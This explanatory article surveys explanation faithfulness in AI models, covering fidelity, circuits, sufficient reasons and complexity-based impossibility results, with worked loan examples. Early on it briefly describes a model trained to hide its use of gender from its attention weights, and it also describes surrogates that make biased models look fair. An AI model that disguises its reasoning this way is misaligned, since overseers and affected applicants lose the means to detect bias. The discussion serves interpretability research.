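# Degrees and scope of explanation faithfulness: all-or-nothing or graded, per input or across all inputs

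## What it means for an explanation to match a model

An explanation of an AI model is an account of how the model turns inputs into outputs, in terms a person can follow. People want explanations because most modern models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. An explanation might be a short rule that imitates the model, or a list of the input features that most influenced its output. It is faithful if it correctly represents how the model reaches its outputs.

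Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness is all-or-nothing, so that any mismatch with the model makes an explanation unfaithful, or a matter of degree. They also disagree about whether to judge the match on the one input being explained, on average over many inputs, or on the input where the explanation and the model differ most.

Mistakes about faithfulness can do harm. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an experiment on attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word of a text. Researchers trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while it still used gender in its predictions. A user who took the attention weights as an explanation could have judged the model unbiased and safe to deploy.

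Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to its audience, and it is separate from faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. Everybody would be convinced by a list of the reasons they would have used themselves, even though it has nothing to do with the model.

### Explanations, faithfulness and fidelity

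*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as the information that passes from the model to the user. Some explanations are themselves small models, called surrogates, that take an input and return an output. A typical surrogate is a short decision tree that imitates a large network. Other explanations score the input features by importance or point to similar examples.

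Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers every input the model may receive, and a local one covers a single input or a small region around it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to an input and follows a branch after each result. A small tree serves as its own global explanation because a person can understand all of it. A large tree may be too large to understand as a whole, but the few tests on the path an input takes still explain the decision for that input.

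Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions agree with the model's outputs. To measure it for a surrogate model, testers simply run both models on the same inputs and count how often they agree. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reports this definition from earlier work. A list of important features makes no predictions on its own, so testers have to use it to produce some. They may keep the listed features, reset the others to a neutral baseline and run the model again, or they may give the explanation to an observer who then guesses what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its test on the second method, and counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

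An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong, though many authors, including Subhash and colleagues, treat fidelity and faithfulness as the same thing. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms. Two programs can put every list into the same order by entirely different steps, so a description of the first predicts all of the second's outputs but misdescribes how it works. High fidelity is therefore evidence of faithfulness but not proof of it. Low fidelity in a surrogate counts directly against its faithfulness, because if its output differs from the model's on some input, it has got something about the model wrong there. With a feature list, the fault may instead lie in how the tester turned the list into a prediction.

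Fidelity gets most of the attention because it is the part people can measure. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. Lyu and colleagues found that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and that researchers tend to define it by whichever test they use.

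### A loan model with sixteen applicants

To make these definitions concrete, suppose a lender's model takes four yes/no features of each applicant: high income, low debt, long credit history, and employed. It approves the loan if income is high and either debt is low or the applicant has both a long credit history and a job. These features give 16 possible applicants, all equally likely.

The explanation "approve if income is high and debt is low" gives the same result as the model, refusal, for all eight applicants without a high income. The results for the other eight are as follows.

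| Low debt | Long history | Employed | Model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | **refuse** |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The explanation agrees with the model on 15 of the 16 applicants, a fidelity of 93.75%. The exception is the applicant with a high income, high debt, a long history and a job, whom the model approves. This fidelity should be compared with the 68.75% baseline set by the useless explanation "refuse everyone", which matches the model on the 11 applicants the model refuses.

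On an all-or-nothing view, the two-feature rule is not faithful, because it leaves out one of the model's routes to approval. Those who follow Jacovi and Goldberg in asking for degrees of faithfulness can call it largely faithful and say by how much. The answer also depends on which inputs are considered. If an applicant has a high income and low debt, those two facts guarantee approval whatever the other two features are (the literature calls this a sufficient reason). The rule can therefore pass even a strict test for that applicant and fail it for the model as a whole. Whether faithfulness comes in degrees is a separate question from which inputs an explanation must cover.

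### Average error and worst-case error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, expresses the choice of scope mathematically. The model f and the explanation g are both treated as functions from inputs to outputs. The error at a single input x is the distance d(f(x), g(x)) between their outputs. For a yes/no decision, the natural choice is d = 0 when they agree and d = 1 when they disagree.

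The expected error is the average of these distances over a probability distribution D, which states how often each input turns up:

E_D(f, g) = E[d(f(x), g(x))], where x follows D.

The worst-case error is the largest distance anywhere:

E_∞(f, g) = sup d(f(x), g(x)), over all inputs x.

Here "sup", short for supremum, means the maximum, or the ceiling that the values approach if there is no single largest one.

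In the loan example, the expected error is 1/16 because one applicant in 16 has an error of 1 and the rest have an error of 0. The worst-case error is 1, the maximum for a yes/no explanation.

The expected error can never exceed the worst-case error, and Rao's proof takes a few lines. By definition no individual distance is larger than E_∞. Replace every distance in the average by E_∞, and the average can only rise or stay the same. But the average of a constant is that constant, so

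E_D(f, g) = Σ D(x) · d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ Σ D(x) · E_∞(f, g) = E_∞(f, g),

where the last step holds because the probabilities D(x) add up to 1. (For continuous inputs an integral takes the place of the sum.) The two errors are equal only if practically all the probability falls on inputs where the explanation does as badly as it ever does.

A bound on the worst-case error is therefore also a bound on the average error, under any distribution. A bound on the average limits the worst case much less. Suppose a lender uses 20 yes/no features instead of four, which gives 1,048,576 possible applicants, and an explanation is wrong about just one of them. If all applicants are equally likely, its expected error is below one in a million, but its worst-case error is still 1. An average also doesn't show how the error is spread across applicants. Suppose the loan model gave a probability of repayment instead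 of a decision, and an explanation missed that probability by exactly 1/16 for every applicant. Its expected error would be 1/16, the same as for the two-feature rule, but its worst-case error would also be 1/16 instead of 1.

Neither number can be interpreted until someone states which inputs count. The expected error depends on D. If half of the lender's real applicants had a high income, high debt, a long history and a job, the fidelity of the two-feature rule could be no higher than 50%, even though the model and the rule were the same. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point with a program that recognises animals. An explanation that ignores marsupials may be reasonable if people use the program in North America, but not in Australia. The worst-case error depends on which inputs are in the set, but not on how common each one is. Excluding that one kind of applicant lowers it from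 1 to 0. If a tester takes the worst case over a restricted set, the inequality above holds only when D puts all its probability inside that set.

### Circuits and ablation

With 16 applicants, anyone can check every row, but a language model accepts far more possible texts than anyone could list. Researchers who explain a language model often want to know which of its internal parts do a particular job, as well as which input words mattered. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these parts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe its aim as reverse-engineering a network into smaller subnetworks responsible for specific behaviours. These subnetworks are called circuits.

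*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use because it is small. The model has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and 12 MLP layers, which process the information at each word. About 32,000 connections join these parts. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". A circuit for this behaviour is a small set of the connections that can produce the answer without the others.

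Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with something uninformative and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. Khadka substitutes the model's activity on a corrupted prompt, in which a name is swapped so that the right answer changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation, which fixes each part outside the circuit at its average activity over a dataset.

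Suppose one part of the loan model outputs 1 if debt is low and 0 otherwise, and another part outputs 1 if history and employment both hold and 0 otherwise. A final step approves a high-income applicant if the two outputs add up to at least one half. The history-and-employment part outputs 1 for four of the 16 applicants, so its mean is 1/4. Mean ablation fixes its output at 1/4, and the sum then reaches one half only when debt is low. The ablated model follows exactly the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low", with its one error.

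The value that replaces an ablated part affects the result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the criticism that mean ablation can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and can remove variation the network depends on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the output on a given input should stay nearly the same under any combination of full or partial ablations of the parts that supposedly don't matter.

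### KL divergence

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next word, so "agree" and "disagree" are too coarse. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the full model's probabilities and Q for the circuit's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over all words w.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the full model gives "John" 90% and "Mary" 10%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.31, so the order matters. The divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the circuit gives zero probability to a word that has a nonzero probability in the full model.

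Khadka turns this into a score, 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a similar score based on averages over a dataset. It subtracts the performance of a fully ablated network from both the circuit's average performance and the full model's, then divides the circuit's result by the model's. Circuit researchers call such scores "faithfulness", but the scores compare outputs, so they measure fidelity, even though computing them requires intervening inside the network. Baselines matter here as much as they did for the loan rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit does better than all of its random sets.

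### Replacement networks

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. One remedy is to train a second network whose units are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one place in the model from a large set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder, as described in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), learns to produce a component's output from its input, so it can replace the component's computation. The number of features can be very large, with 163,840 in each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Both kinds of replacement network are trained to reconstruct accurately and to keep few features active, and these goals conflict.

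*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features. The most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts, which were fairly hard because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the team adds the remaining reconstruction error back in as a correction and freezes the attention patterns, which makes the outputs match exactly by construction. The team warns that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they also perturb individual features in tests, which show that both networks react mostly alike, with some deviations.

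Researchers now disagree about whether interpretability needs a second network at all. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and can study the original network directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Explanations in terms of the model's own neurons would avoid the reconstruction error of a replacement network, though a short list of neurons can still leave out others that matter. Most current tools instead rely on sparse autoencoders and transcoders, directions in the model's activity, or separate models that describe that activity in words.

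## The case for faithfulness as all or nothing

Suppose a loan applicant has a high income, high debt and a long credit history, but no job. The model refuses the loan, and the lender explains the refusal with the two-feature rule, "approve if income is high and debt is low". The rule and the model agree about this applicant, but someone who believes the rule will think that only paying off debt can help, when finding a job would also secure the loan. On the strict view, the rule is unfaithful because a rule with exceptions is not the reason the model used.

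The exceptions can also fall on the people who most need the explanation. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, describe a credit-scoring model that gives everyone from one ethnic group a low score. Most of the group have low incomes, so a surrogate that uses only income can imitate the model well while making it look unbiased. To put numbers on this, suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the group, 90 of those 100 have low incomes, and the model scores everyone else by income alone. The surrogate has a fidelity of 99% because it is wrong only about the group's ten high earners, but they are the only applicants whose scores reveal the discrimination.

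A strict claim is also easy to test. One approved applicant with high debt refutes the claim that the model approves only people with low debt. Testing the claim that a rule is right 94% of the time requires a sample of applicants drawn from an agreed distribution, and a defender of the rule can always dispute the distribution.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jacovi and Goldberg, who consider the strict standard unattainable, observed that researchers mostly use it to show, by counterexample, that an explanation method fails. In the best-known case, *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. For each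 text, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the output almost unchanged.

Jain and Wallace found such weights for many texts in every dataset. On one negative film review, the network's own weights stressed the word "waste", while another set stressed "was" and gave the same output. The two words cannot both be the main reason for the prediction. They also ranked the words by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The average correlation between this ranking and the ranking by attention was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. There were exceptions, such as hospital records with telltale words for diabetes,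 where moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted them separately for each text, after disconnecting the component that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention weights offer one explanation among several, so finding a second does not make the first false. On two news datasets, networks that gave every word equal weight did almost as well as networks with learned attention, so changing the learned weights on those datasets proves little.

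They then ran a fairer version of the test by training complete models to copy each original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. On all four datasets, these adversaries were as accurate as the originals, and their attention differed from the originals' by an average of at least 0.4, where the maximum is 0.69. Counterexamples therefore exist even when a trained model has to produce them, although they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found.

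The adversaries' weights were less useful, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversary. Adversarial weights did worse than the originals on three datasets and equally well on the fourth. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention carries real information about which words matter. They still conceded that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

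Later work did not settle the matter. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that one must know which explanations are plausible for the dataset to tell whether very different weights are a trick or a second good explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

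Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the test with trained adversaries assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Two sorting programs that produce the same lists by different steps violate this assumption, and each needs its own explanation. Likewise, an adversary with different attention may be a different model with its own correct explanation. The dispute did refute the strong claim that attention weights pick out the only words that could account for a prediction. It did not refute weaker claims, partly because nobody had specified what attention weights are supposed to show about a model.

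Potyka and colleagues define a positive feature score as faithful only if raising the feature raises the model's output, and a negative score as faithful only if raising the feature lowers the output. If the output first falls and then rises as the feature grows, no single score can be faithful for all inputs, only near a particular one.

### Sufficient reasons

Logic-based methods give an explanation an exact meaning. Let f be the model, x an input and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

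f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on the features in S.

Take the loan applicant who has all four features. Write I for high income, D for low debt, H for long history and E for employed, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The model approves when I ∧ (D ∨ (H ∧ E)) equals 1, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Setting I = 1 and D = 1 gives

1 ∧ (1 ∨ (H ∧ E)) = 1,

whatever H and E are. So {high income, low debt} is a sufficient reason for this approval. It is also minimal, meaning that neither feature can go. Without the condition on income the set would cover people with low incomes, whom the model refuses. Without the condition on debt it would cover people with high debt and no job, whom the model also refuses.

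The set {high income, long history, employed} is a second minimal sufficient reason for the same approval, though not the smallest, since it has three features and the first has two. Both reasons are true, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that one explanation need not exclude another is no objection here.

The usual way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and try deleting them one at a time, leaving a feature out if the remaining ones still guarantee the output (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*). The order can change the result. For the applicant with all four features, trying debt first leads to the three-feature reason, while trying history first leads to {high income, low debt}. The deletions also have to happen in sequence because, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAME*,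 it may be safe to delete either of two features but not both. Here either debt or history can be deleted, but deleting both leaves a set that covers an applicant with high debt and a short history, whom the model refuses.

Sufficient reasons would also expose the credit-scoring model that discriminates. A high earner from outside the ethnic group gets a good score but would get a low one as a member of the group, so every sufficient reason for the good score must include ethnicity. But a sufficient reason cannot describe the model's internal steps, because it only guarantees an output, and two programs with the same outputs have the same sufficient reasons.

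### How often popular explanations fail the test

Ignatiev and colleagues used this definition to audit two popular methods, LIME and Anchor. LIME scores features by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near the input. Anchor searches for a short rule that nearly always preserves the output on sampled variations of the input. The team used both methods to explain the predictions of boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. For each explanation, they then used a logic solver to search all possible inputs for one that fitted the explanation but received a different output. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found such a counterexample.

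| What the model predicts | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Loans that turn out bad | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Credit risk (German data) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

The table does not show how often the explanations mislead, because a single counterexample anywhere counts as a failure, even if no real person has that combination of features. Neither method comes with a guarantee over all inputs. But some counterexamples are quite ordinary. In a small dataset of animals, Anchor's explanation for why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile was that it had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The dataset also includes a toad with none of these, which the model classifies as an amphibian.

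In a newer audit, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) explained the decisions of neural networks that classify images, and let the pixels outside an explanation change only by a limited amount. Even with far-fetched inputs ruled out in this way, most explanations from the heuristic methods Anchor and SIS, which both sample variations of the input, were insufficient. Anchor's explanations were sufficient for 25% of images of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs and 17% of traffic signs. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%.

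### Length and computational hardness

The guarantee makes explanations longer. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, Ignatiev and colleagues found that Anchor's explanations averaged 2.2 features, while minimal sufficient reasons averaged 9.0 and the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research in which people could handle only about four or five interacting elements at once. In their example, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, and they would rather show the applicant two conditions that lead to approval with 98% probability.

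A defender of the strict view can answer that if the model's decision depends on nine features, an explanation that lists only two leaves something out. This answer works only if all nine features matter, which may be impossible to check for large networks.

Sufficient reasons are hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues note that checking whether one set of features is sufficient is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding a minimal reason takes one such check per feature. Finding the smallest is harder still, because it involves determining whether any set of a given size preserves the output however the other features are filled in. Even confirming a proposed set means solving an NP-hard problem. Problems of this kind belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is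 Σ₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class, for both neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

### How far the methods scale

Hardness results describe the worst case, and the strict standard is practical for models of moderate size on tabular data. Ignatiev and colleagues checked an explanation of their boosted trees in 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, and turned a faulty one into a minimal sufficient reason in 0.12 to 8.26 seconds. Finding the smallest sufficient reason from scratch took 63 seconds on the German credit data and under two seconds on each of the other datasets.

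Explanations for image networks take much more computation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested networks with up to 230,000 activations, the non-linear units that make verification hard. On the two larger networks, an ordinary sufficient reason took between 45 minutes and seven hours per image. For handwritten digits, the largest network's explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels. The method keeps any pixel it cannot rule out, and the solver ran out of time on every one of these pixels, so none had been shown to be necessary.

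Their remedy is to report the uncertainty by sorting the pixels into those that provably don't matter, those for which the solver found a change that alters the output, and those it could not decide. While testing later pixels, the method lets the undecided ones vary too, which makes output-changing examples easier to find. For the same digits and network, this took 74 minutes per image instead of four hours, identified 207 pixels that can change the output, and left 249 undecided. These averages cover only three images.

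Other teams save time with conservative approximations. Bassan and colleagues merge similar neurons into a smaller network whose range of possible outputs always contains the original's output. Any reason that is sufficient for the small network is then sufficient for the original, and the method restores neurons only where the approximation is too coarse. This cut computing time by 36% to 56%. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate bounds on the output that let them discard many features at once. They produced the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common image network design, on a task where exact methods are intractable. However, the explanation may include features it doesn't need.

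All of this work uses models far smaller than a large language model. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has 17 million parameters, while large language models have billions. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) concedes that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, but says that it is improving quickly and that explanation methods will improve with it. The paper also proposes using models that are easier to explain, such as additive models, which compute a separate score from each feature and add the scores up. An algorithm can work out how much harm each feature could do if it varied, then let features vary one by one, starting with the least harmful and stopping before the decision could change. Finding the smallest sufficient reason this way takes only a logarithmic number of checks.

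Purely additive models leave out interactions, in which the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of another. An additive model could still reproduce the loan decisions by giving five points for a high income, two for low debt and one each for a long history and a job, and approving at seven points. But no additive model can represent a rule under which having a job helps some applicants and hurts others. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing interactions makes finding the smallest reason Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each interaction involves no more than some fixed number of features. The paper gives two ways around this. One is to use models in which the interactions overlap very little. The other is to require that the output stay the same even if a free feature takes different values in different parts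 of the model at once. No real input can do this, but allowing it lets the solver examine each part separately. A reason that meets this stronger requirement is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, though it may list more features than necessary.

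## The argument that no simpler explanation is fully faithful

Several authors argue that the strict standard is impossible to meet, at least for any explanation simpler than the model itself. If they are right, faster solvers would not help, though they would otherwise make strict explanations quicker to compute.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes, "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin argues that an explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information, so by the pigeonhole principle it must deviate from that reasoning on some inputs. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) lists the claim that explanations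 are necessarily wrong among the field's problems.

The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Here the pigeons are models and the holes are explanations. With four yes/no features there are 16 possible applicants, and a model can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible models. If a lender explains its models only with rules such as "approve if income is high and debt is low", each rule can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it. That gives 3⁴ = 81 rules, or 82 including "refuse everyone", so at most 82 of the 65,536 models can have an exact explanation of this kind. The loan model is not one of them, because it approves five applicants and these rules can only approve 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 or 0.

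But if the lender also allows the word "or", the one sentence that defines the loan model also explains it exactly. So the pigeonhole principle shows that a limited stock of explanations cannot fit every model, but not that any particular model lacks an exact explanation. Rudin's version of the argument has a similar gap. The sentence has the same outputs as the model, but if the model is a network with a million parameters, people would still need the sentence to understand it. Rudin would reply that the lender should discard the network and use the sentence, which may be good advice, but the sentence would still be a correct explanation of the network.

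Jacovi and Goldberg infer that an explanation that loses information must deviate from the model. This also assumes that the explanation covers every input. A sufficient reason covers only the inputs that meet its conditions. For example, "High income and low debt guarantee approval" is true even though it omits the other route to a loan.

Omissions can still mislead. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) examines this problem in counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have altered the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might have been approved with either lower debt or a job, and the lender can choose which one to mention. If the other factor were ethnicity instead of employment, a lender who mentioned only debt would hide the discrimination without saying anything false.

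### Kolmogorov complexity and the gap theorem

Rao makes "simpler" precise with Kolmogorov complexity. Many programs can compute the same function g correctly for every input. Take the shortest of them, count its bits, and the result is K(g), the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A function that approves everyone has a very short program. For a function with no pattern at all, the program has to store the answers one by one. The choice of programming language matters little for large functions, because a translator of fixed length can run programs from one language in another, so switching languages changes K by at most a constant. (For something as small as the loan model, the constant could outweigh everything else.)

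For a model f and a budget of k bits, Rao defines the explanation error function as the smallest error that any explanation within the budget can achieve:

ε_f(k) = inf E(f, g), over all g with K(g) ≤ k,

where E is either the expected or the worst-case error. A larger budget never makes the smallest error worse. The error reaches zero at k = K(f) at the latest, because the model then fits the budget as its own explanation.

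Rao's complexity gap theorem is that if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The proof is short. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then g and f would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. That would mean K(f) ≤ K(g), which contradicts the assumption. (Rao's statement also allows for a constant, which the proof doesn't need.)

The theorem is correct but follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't show how large the mismatch is. For a yes/no decision, a single mismatch makes the worst-case error 1. But if a model outputs a probability of repayment to ten decimal places, an explanation that rounds every probability to two places may be much simpler and is never off by more than 0.005.

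### Most models, and a given model

Few possible models have a short exact explanation. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a complexity of k bits or less, because there are only that many programs of up to k bits. With 20 yes/no features, there are 1,048,576 possible applicants and therefore 2^1,048,576 possible models. A plain list of a model's answers takes 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand of these models have a program that is at least 11 bits shorter.

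Rao also makes a stronger claim, that for almost every model chosen at random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false, because an explanation can store the answers for 60% of inputs and, for the other 40%, always give whichever answer is more common among them. It is then wrong on at most 20% of all inputs. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, where Rao treats the smaller of two exponential terms as the larger. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the list's length, or roughly 189,000 bits for 20 features. A patternless model is therefore still very hard to explain, although the explanation's error falls steadily as its length increases.

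However, trained models are not random draws from all possible models. If a model ignores 16 of the 20 features and applies the loan rule to the other four, one sentence describes all 1,048,576 answers. A lender cannot use the counting argument to find out which kind of model it has. It cannot calculate K(f) directly either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short exact program would prove that K(f) is small, but K(f) could still be small if the search failed.

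A network's parameter file, together with the code that runs it, is one program for the function. Their combined size is therefore an upper limit on K(f), but the shortest program may be much smaller. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function. If a network with a billion parameters has learned exactly the loan rule, K(f) is just the complexity of that rule.

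Smooth models show the same difference between the complexity an explanation may need and the complexity it must have. Suppose the features are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model's outputs for any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs. Rao divides the space of inputs into small boxes and records one output for each. Keeping every error within 0.1 takes 10,000 boxes for four features and more than 600 billion billion for 16. These figures apply to one method, and a particular model may be much easier to describe. Rao also states a lower limit on the error for every smooth model, but this limit fails for a model that always gives the same output, which a tiny program can reproduce without error. The proof wrongly assumes that the output varies within each region as much as smoothness allows.

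### Inputs that never occur

The gap theorem concerns all possible inputs. In a lemma, Rao extends it to the expected error, which is above zero for any explanation with K(g) < K(f). With a finite number of inputs, this is true if every input has some chance of occurring, but it can fail if some inputs never occur.

Suppose one of the 20 features records whether the applicant is a company, and the lender serves only private individuals. The model follows the loan rule for individuals, but nobody trained it on companies, and its answers for the 524,288 possible companies follow no pattern. The shortest program for this model therefore has to store about half a million answers. Yet the one-sentence loan rule has an expected error of zero, because companies have probability zero.

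Rao tries to rule this out by contradiction. If a simpler model agreed with f on every input that can occur, f could be described by giving that model plus corrections for the remaining inputs. Rao argues that this description would be shorter than K(f), which is impossible. But in the example the corrections alone take about half a million bits, so there is no contradiction.

An amended version of the gap theorem holds for a stated set of inputs S. Any explanation simpler than the shortest program that agrees with the model throughout S must be wrong somewhere in S. The limit then depends on the model's behaviour on S, which may be much simpler than the model as a whole. Rao makes a related point about explanations that only have to hold near one input.

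An explanation of this kind must be given with its limits. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable and where it fails. Rudin objects that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody can tell whether a given explanation falls in the other 10%. The loan rule avoids this objection if the lender adds the words "for private individuals" and stops using the rule once it starts lending to companies.

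### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They cannot define interpretability directly, so they use shortness instead, because nobody can interpret a text too long to read.

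Their model gives each output y a probability Q(y|x) for a prompt x. They measure performance by −log Q(y|x) for the right output, which is low when the model gives that output a high probability. An explanation e_x is completely faithful if a fixed program can recover from it the probability of every output, to any precision. It has |e_x| characters of at most L bits each. The complexity C(y|x) of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. With averages taken over prompts X and right outputs Y, their inequality is

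E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e_X| + 2 log(L·|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Roughly, the model's average loss plus the length of its explanation cannot be less than the complexity of the right outputs.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. A completely faithful explanation supplies all the probabilities, which can be used to build a code that gives likely outputs short code words. The code word for y is about −log Q(y|x) bits long. Since the explanation and the code word are enough to reconstruct y from x, together they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

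Under the inequality, complex outputs require a long explanation only if the model can predict them well, as two invented environments show. In the first, the right reply is always the same string of a million patternless bits. A perfect model has a loss of zero, so a completely faithful explanation needs about a million bits. In the second, the right reply is a fresh run of a million coin flips. These replies are just as complex, but even the best possible model has a loss of about a million bits, and "every flip is fair" is a completely faithful explanation.

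Suzuki and Wang are aware of this. The average loss can never be less than the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable they are, so an inequality based on entropy would put no limit on the length of explanations. They prove that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, using an environment like the one with the fixed string. The proof does not establish whether human language is such an environment. They concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity term in practice, and rely instead on the history of the field: programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived.

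The explanation length that the inequality can require is also limited, because a program can store an output word for word, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a 300-word reply, the inequality can require an explanation of roughly 300 words at most, which anyone can read. For a loan decision, where the output is a single bit, it requires nothing. It could require far more for an image with millions of pixels. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, noting that these must be about as long as the longest explanation for any one prompt. Applying their proof to thousands of prompts at once would give a stronger lower bound, because one text would have to account for all the replies, but that bound would still depend on a complexity nobody can measure.

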